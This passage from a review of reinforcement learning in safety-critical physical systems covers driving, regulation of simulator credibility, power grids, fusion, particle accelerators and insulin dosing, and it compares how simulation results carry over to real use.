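A policy trained only with copies of itself can also develop habits that human drivers don't share. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) addresses this by adding recordings of people driving to the training. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of recordings lowered the policy's at-fault collision rate in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Using 1,000 maps and no recordings lowered it to 5.8%, so more varied roads helped more than the recordings did.

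Other groups are working on the remaining steps to a real vehicle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a policy that receives exact positions, then trains a second policy to imitate it from camera images. The second policy did well on benchmarks made from real observations, which test its vision more than its control of a car. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company generates dangerous simulated traffic to train its trucks, for example by ordering 60% of the other drivers to change lanes at once. A separate safety layer checks the truck's planned paths for collisions. The company gives no measured results for the training or the safety layer.

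### Do simulated driving tests predict real ones?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compare sensor data or what the software detects in it.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulated test can mislead. It causes *false confidence* if the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* if the vehicle fails only in simulation. Suppose a vehicle would really fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios, and the simulator reveals 15 of these failures but adds 30 that wouldn't happen in reality. The simulated and real results then match in 96.5% of scenarios, even though the simulator missed a quarter of the real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues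 therefore ask researchers to run the same tests in both settings and report both kinds of error.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios in simulation, then repeated a selection with a real self-driving car on a test track. Simulation was an effective way to find scenarios worth running on the track. But a hand-picked set of scenarios can't show how many failures the simulator would miss in ordinary driving.

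### What regulators ask of a simulator

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Manufacturers may use virtual tests as evidence if they show that their simulation is credible in five respects:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
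- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The manufacturer of the vehicle that brakes before a wall would have to compare simulated stops with measured ones and state which speeds and road surfaces the comparison covers. If it had measured stops only on dry asphalt, its simulated stops on ice would not count as evidence.

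The regulation also suggests a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion km, slightly less than Apple's researchers simulated in ten days. Simulation can therefore cover the required distance in days, but the result is only evidence of safety if the simulator is credible.

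The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The rules set the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

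Under these rules, manufacturers have to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. They then combine the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft didn't rely on a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers have to keep monitoring their vehicles after the sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A late proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

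UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal gave January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the 1958 agreement normally allows about six months between notice of a new regulation and its entry into force. In September 2026, UN experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

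Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels after a workshop in May 2026.

### Power grids: live data, simulated consequences

A grid controller has to keep voltages typically within 5% of normal and the current in each line below its limit. In Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions organised by the French grid operator RTE, learned controllers rearrange the connections of a simulated grid as demand changes. If a line stays overloaded too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines. The run ends if the grid collapses, so the controller is never trained to restore power after a blackout.

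After a short circuit on a power grid, motors can draw so much current that voltages stay low, and the controller may have to cut off some customers within seconds. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for this on a standard test grid with 39 connection points. The policy receives a large penalty if voltages haven't recovered a few seconds after the fault, and smaller ones for low voltages and for the amount of demand it cuts. They tested it only in simulation.

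*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that connects learned controllers to live data at a control centre in Jiangsu province, China. The prototype exchanges data with the centre's software every five minutes and takes less than a second to propose changes that correct voltages and line flows and reduce losses. The published results come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. These snapshots contain combinations of demand and equipment failures that no textbook grid has, but a model still predicts the effect of each proposed change.

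Chen, Qu and colleagues (2022) review the field in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* and name safety, robustness, scalability and data as the critical issues. Field trials of emergency control would also take a long time, since observing 60 severe faults would take 12 years in a region that has five a year. Even if the controller handled all 60 correctly, its failure rate could be as high as 4.9%. Most of the evidence for emergency control will therefore have to come from simulation, probably supplemented by running the controller in the background during real faults while existing equipment responds to them.

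### Fusion: shaping a plasma

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. Their simulator used physical equations to calculate how the plasma and the coil currents affect each other, and they varied uncertain plasma properties during training.

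The fusion engineers enforced operating limits by ending the simulated run and penalizing the policy if a coil current rose too high, or if the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge twisted too tightly for the plasma to remain stable. They used the same method to keep the policy out of conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, since a policy can't exploit errors in a region it has learned to avoid. This takes less work than correcting the simulator there, but it works only for errors the engineers already know about.

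The policies then ran on the real tokamak without further training. TCV's conventional controller created the plasma, then the policy took over. In the main demonstration, the root-mean-square error was 0.78 cm for the plasma's shape and 0.59% for its current. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds.

In a follow-up, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, cut training time to a third or less, and confirmed the improvements with new experiments on TCV.

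In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked on a different constraint, avoiding *tearing instabilities*, which break up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and can end the discharge abruptly. Equations predict these instabilities poorly, so the team trained a neural network on past discharges of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict both the plasma pressure and the risk of tearing. The policy earned a reward for high pressure when the predicted risk was below a threshold, and a negative reward when it was above.

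On the real DIII-D, the policy adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape and kept the predicted risk within its limit. Its simulator was learned from DIII-D's records, which include many discharges that became unstable. This gave it an advantage over the learned simulator in Singh's study of a walking robot, which was trained on data that contained no falls. However, the demonstration covers only a few discharges, and the limit applies to a prediction that could be wrong.

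### Particle accelerators: many real trials, no guarantees

A particle accelerator uses magnets to steer and focus a beam. Too much stray beam can damage equipment or make it radioactive. Some of the broadest evidence from real machines comes from accelerators, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, November 2026) reviews it.

At AWAKE, an experiment at CERN, a policy trained only in simulation corrected the beam's path to within 2 mm in one or two steps. It did as well as a policy trained on the real beam. Training on the real beam took about half an hour of beam time and reset whenever the policy's actions broke the operating limits.

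At ARES, an accelerator in Hamburg, researchers trained a policy in simulation and varied the incoming beam and the magnets' positions, because they couldn't measure either on the real machine. The reward is the decrease in the logarithm of the beam's error, and any increase counts double. Doubling the error and then halving it therefore brings a penalty of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and a reward of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which discourages the policy from passing through bad settings on the way to good ones. On the real machine, experienced operators reached a slightly smaller final error than the policy but took about ten times as long.

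A later study at ARES compared a learned policy with Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of the machine as it searches for good settings. In 300 simulated trials, the learned policy's median final error was about a tenth of Bayesian optimisation's. In 22 trials on the real accelerator, the learned policy did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin than in simulation.

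Accelerators also change over time. In another AWAKE study, policies that had needed only a few steps took longer or failed when researchers tested them again weeks or months later. Temperature and mechanical settling can alter how a beam responds to the same magnet settings.

Other results come only from simulation. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, researchers simulated a control loop with 16 magnets and jammed one of them at a random setting. The conventional controller failed in every run, while the better of the learned policies succeeded in a third of them. This is a real improvement in robustness, but the policy still fails too often to run the collider.

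Anzalone found that all existing accelerator deployments manage safety with reward penalties, resets or limits on the size of each action. None has a formal safety guarantee, and Anzalone stresses that a single violation can cause irreversible damage.

### Medicine: virtual patients and small trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to replace it. A dosing policy should keep blood glucose between about 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose because it can cause seizures or unconsciousness within hours.

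The standard simulator, UVA/Padova, comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It uses differential equations to describe how a body absorbs meals, takes up insulin and produces glucose. It contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different parameters. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of certain automated insulin systems (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). Developers of those systems could then skip animal testing, but they still had to run a human trial.

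A simulator is a weaker test of a policy that was trained in it. Developers first run a conventional controller on the virtual patients in the preclinical test, but a policy trained on those patients may already have learned to exploit errors in their equations. Developers could avoid this by testing the policy on a second simulator built from different equations.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained policies in a simulator with 30 virtual patients. Because the reward was never positive, a policy could score higher by driving glucose to an extreme and ending the run early, so they added a large penalty to prevent this. Total time with low glucose was 6 simulated days under the learned policies, compared with 4,610 under a conventional controller.

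Human trials have so far been much smaller. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a patient model learned from hospital records and tried it on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre). No patient had severe low glucose, but with only 16 patients the true rate could be as high as 17%. The trial had no control group, and patients often improve in hospital anyway.

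In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained to imitate an existing insulin controller. In 15 adults, glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Both trials had encouraging early results, but neither tested a policy that had learned type 1 dosing by trial and error on virtual patients, so Fox and colleagues' much larger improvement has been shown only in simulation.

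### The cases side by side

The first six rows of the table describe policies that ran on a real machine, with real patients or on live data. The last four describe results from simulation alone.

| Case | Simulator | Constraint | Unsafe events in training | Real use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, Degrave and colleagues | Plasma equations | Coil currents, twist of the field | Run ends with a penalty | TCV | Shape error 0.78 cm |
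| Fusion, Seo, Kim and colleagues | Network trained on past discharges | Predicted tearing risk | Negative reward | DIII-D | Predicted risk stayed within its limit |
| Accelerator, AWAKE (Anzalone) | Beamline model | Operating limits | Reset | AWAKE | Beam within 2 mm in 1–2 steps |
| Accelerator, ARES (Anzalone) | Beam simulator | Beam close to its target | Increases in error count double | ARES | About ten times faster than operators |
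| Insulin, Wang and colleagues | Patient model from hospital records | Glucose range | Lower reward | 16 patients | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Grid, Diao and colleagues | Power-flow calculation | Voltages, line flows | Lower reward | Live data from a control centre | Proposals in under a second |
| Driving, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Gigaflow | Collisions, road edges, red lights | Penalty, larger at high speed | None | 3 million km between incidents |
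| Driving, Sisask and colleagues | Modified PufferDrive | Collisions, road edges, red lights | Collision ends careful drivers' runs | Planned | Few collisions, many red lights run |
| Grid, Huang and colleagues | 39-point test grid | Voltage recovery | Large penalty | None | Policy restores voltage by cutting demand |
| Insulin, Fox and colleagues | 30 virtual patients | Glucose range | Run ends with a large penalty | None | Low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6 |

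None of these ten policies is guaranteed to meet a cost budget on the real system. For most of them, the researchers set no budget and relied instead on penalties and on ending episodes early.

### What makes transfer easier or harder

Transfer is easiest where physical laws determine most of what the simulator has to predict. Engineers can measure a magnet's field precisely, and the beam doesn't change its behaviour because a new policy is in control. Transfer is harder in driving because other drivers do react to the new policy. Medicine falls in between, since patients' bodies follow physical laws but a simulator can't account for every skipped meal, illness or hard run.

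Being able to repeat real trials quickly and safely matters almost as much. A discharge on the TCV tokamak lasts a few seconds, and if the policy loses control of the plasma, researchers can start another. In a larger tokamak such as ITER, a sudden loss of the plasma can damage the machine, so success on TCV doesn't mean that the method is safe enough there. Grid operators can't cause a blackout to test a controller, and doctors can't deliberately give a patient too much insulin.

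The sectors also differ in what happens when the policy switches off. A particle accelerator can stop its beam almost instantly, which prevents further damage whatever the policy did. A car on a motorway has no equally safe option, because braking to a stop can cause a collision from behind. An insulin pump can stop at once, but insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose for hours. The pump therefore needs a long safety margin, and its length depends on how well the simulator predicts the individual patient's response.

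Power grids benefit from well-understood equations and from existing protection, such as relays that disconnect overloaded equipment. But each grid is unique and constantly changing. Jiangsu has only one grid, whereas a carmaker can test a policy on a hundred identical cars, and that grid will have different lines and power stations in five years.
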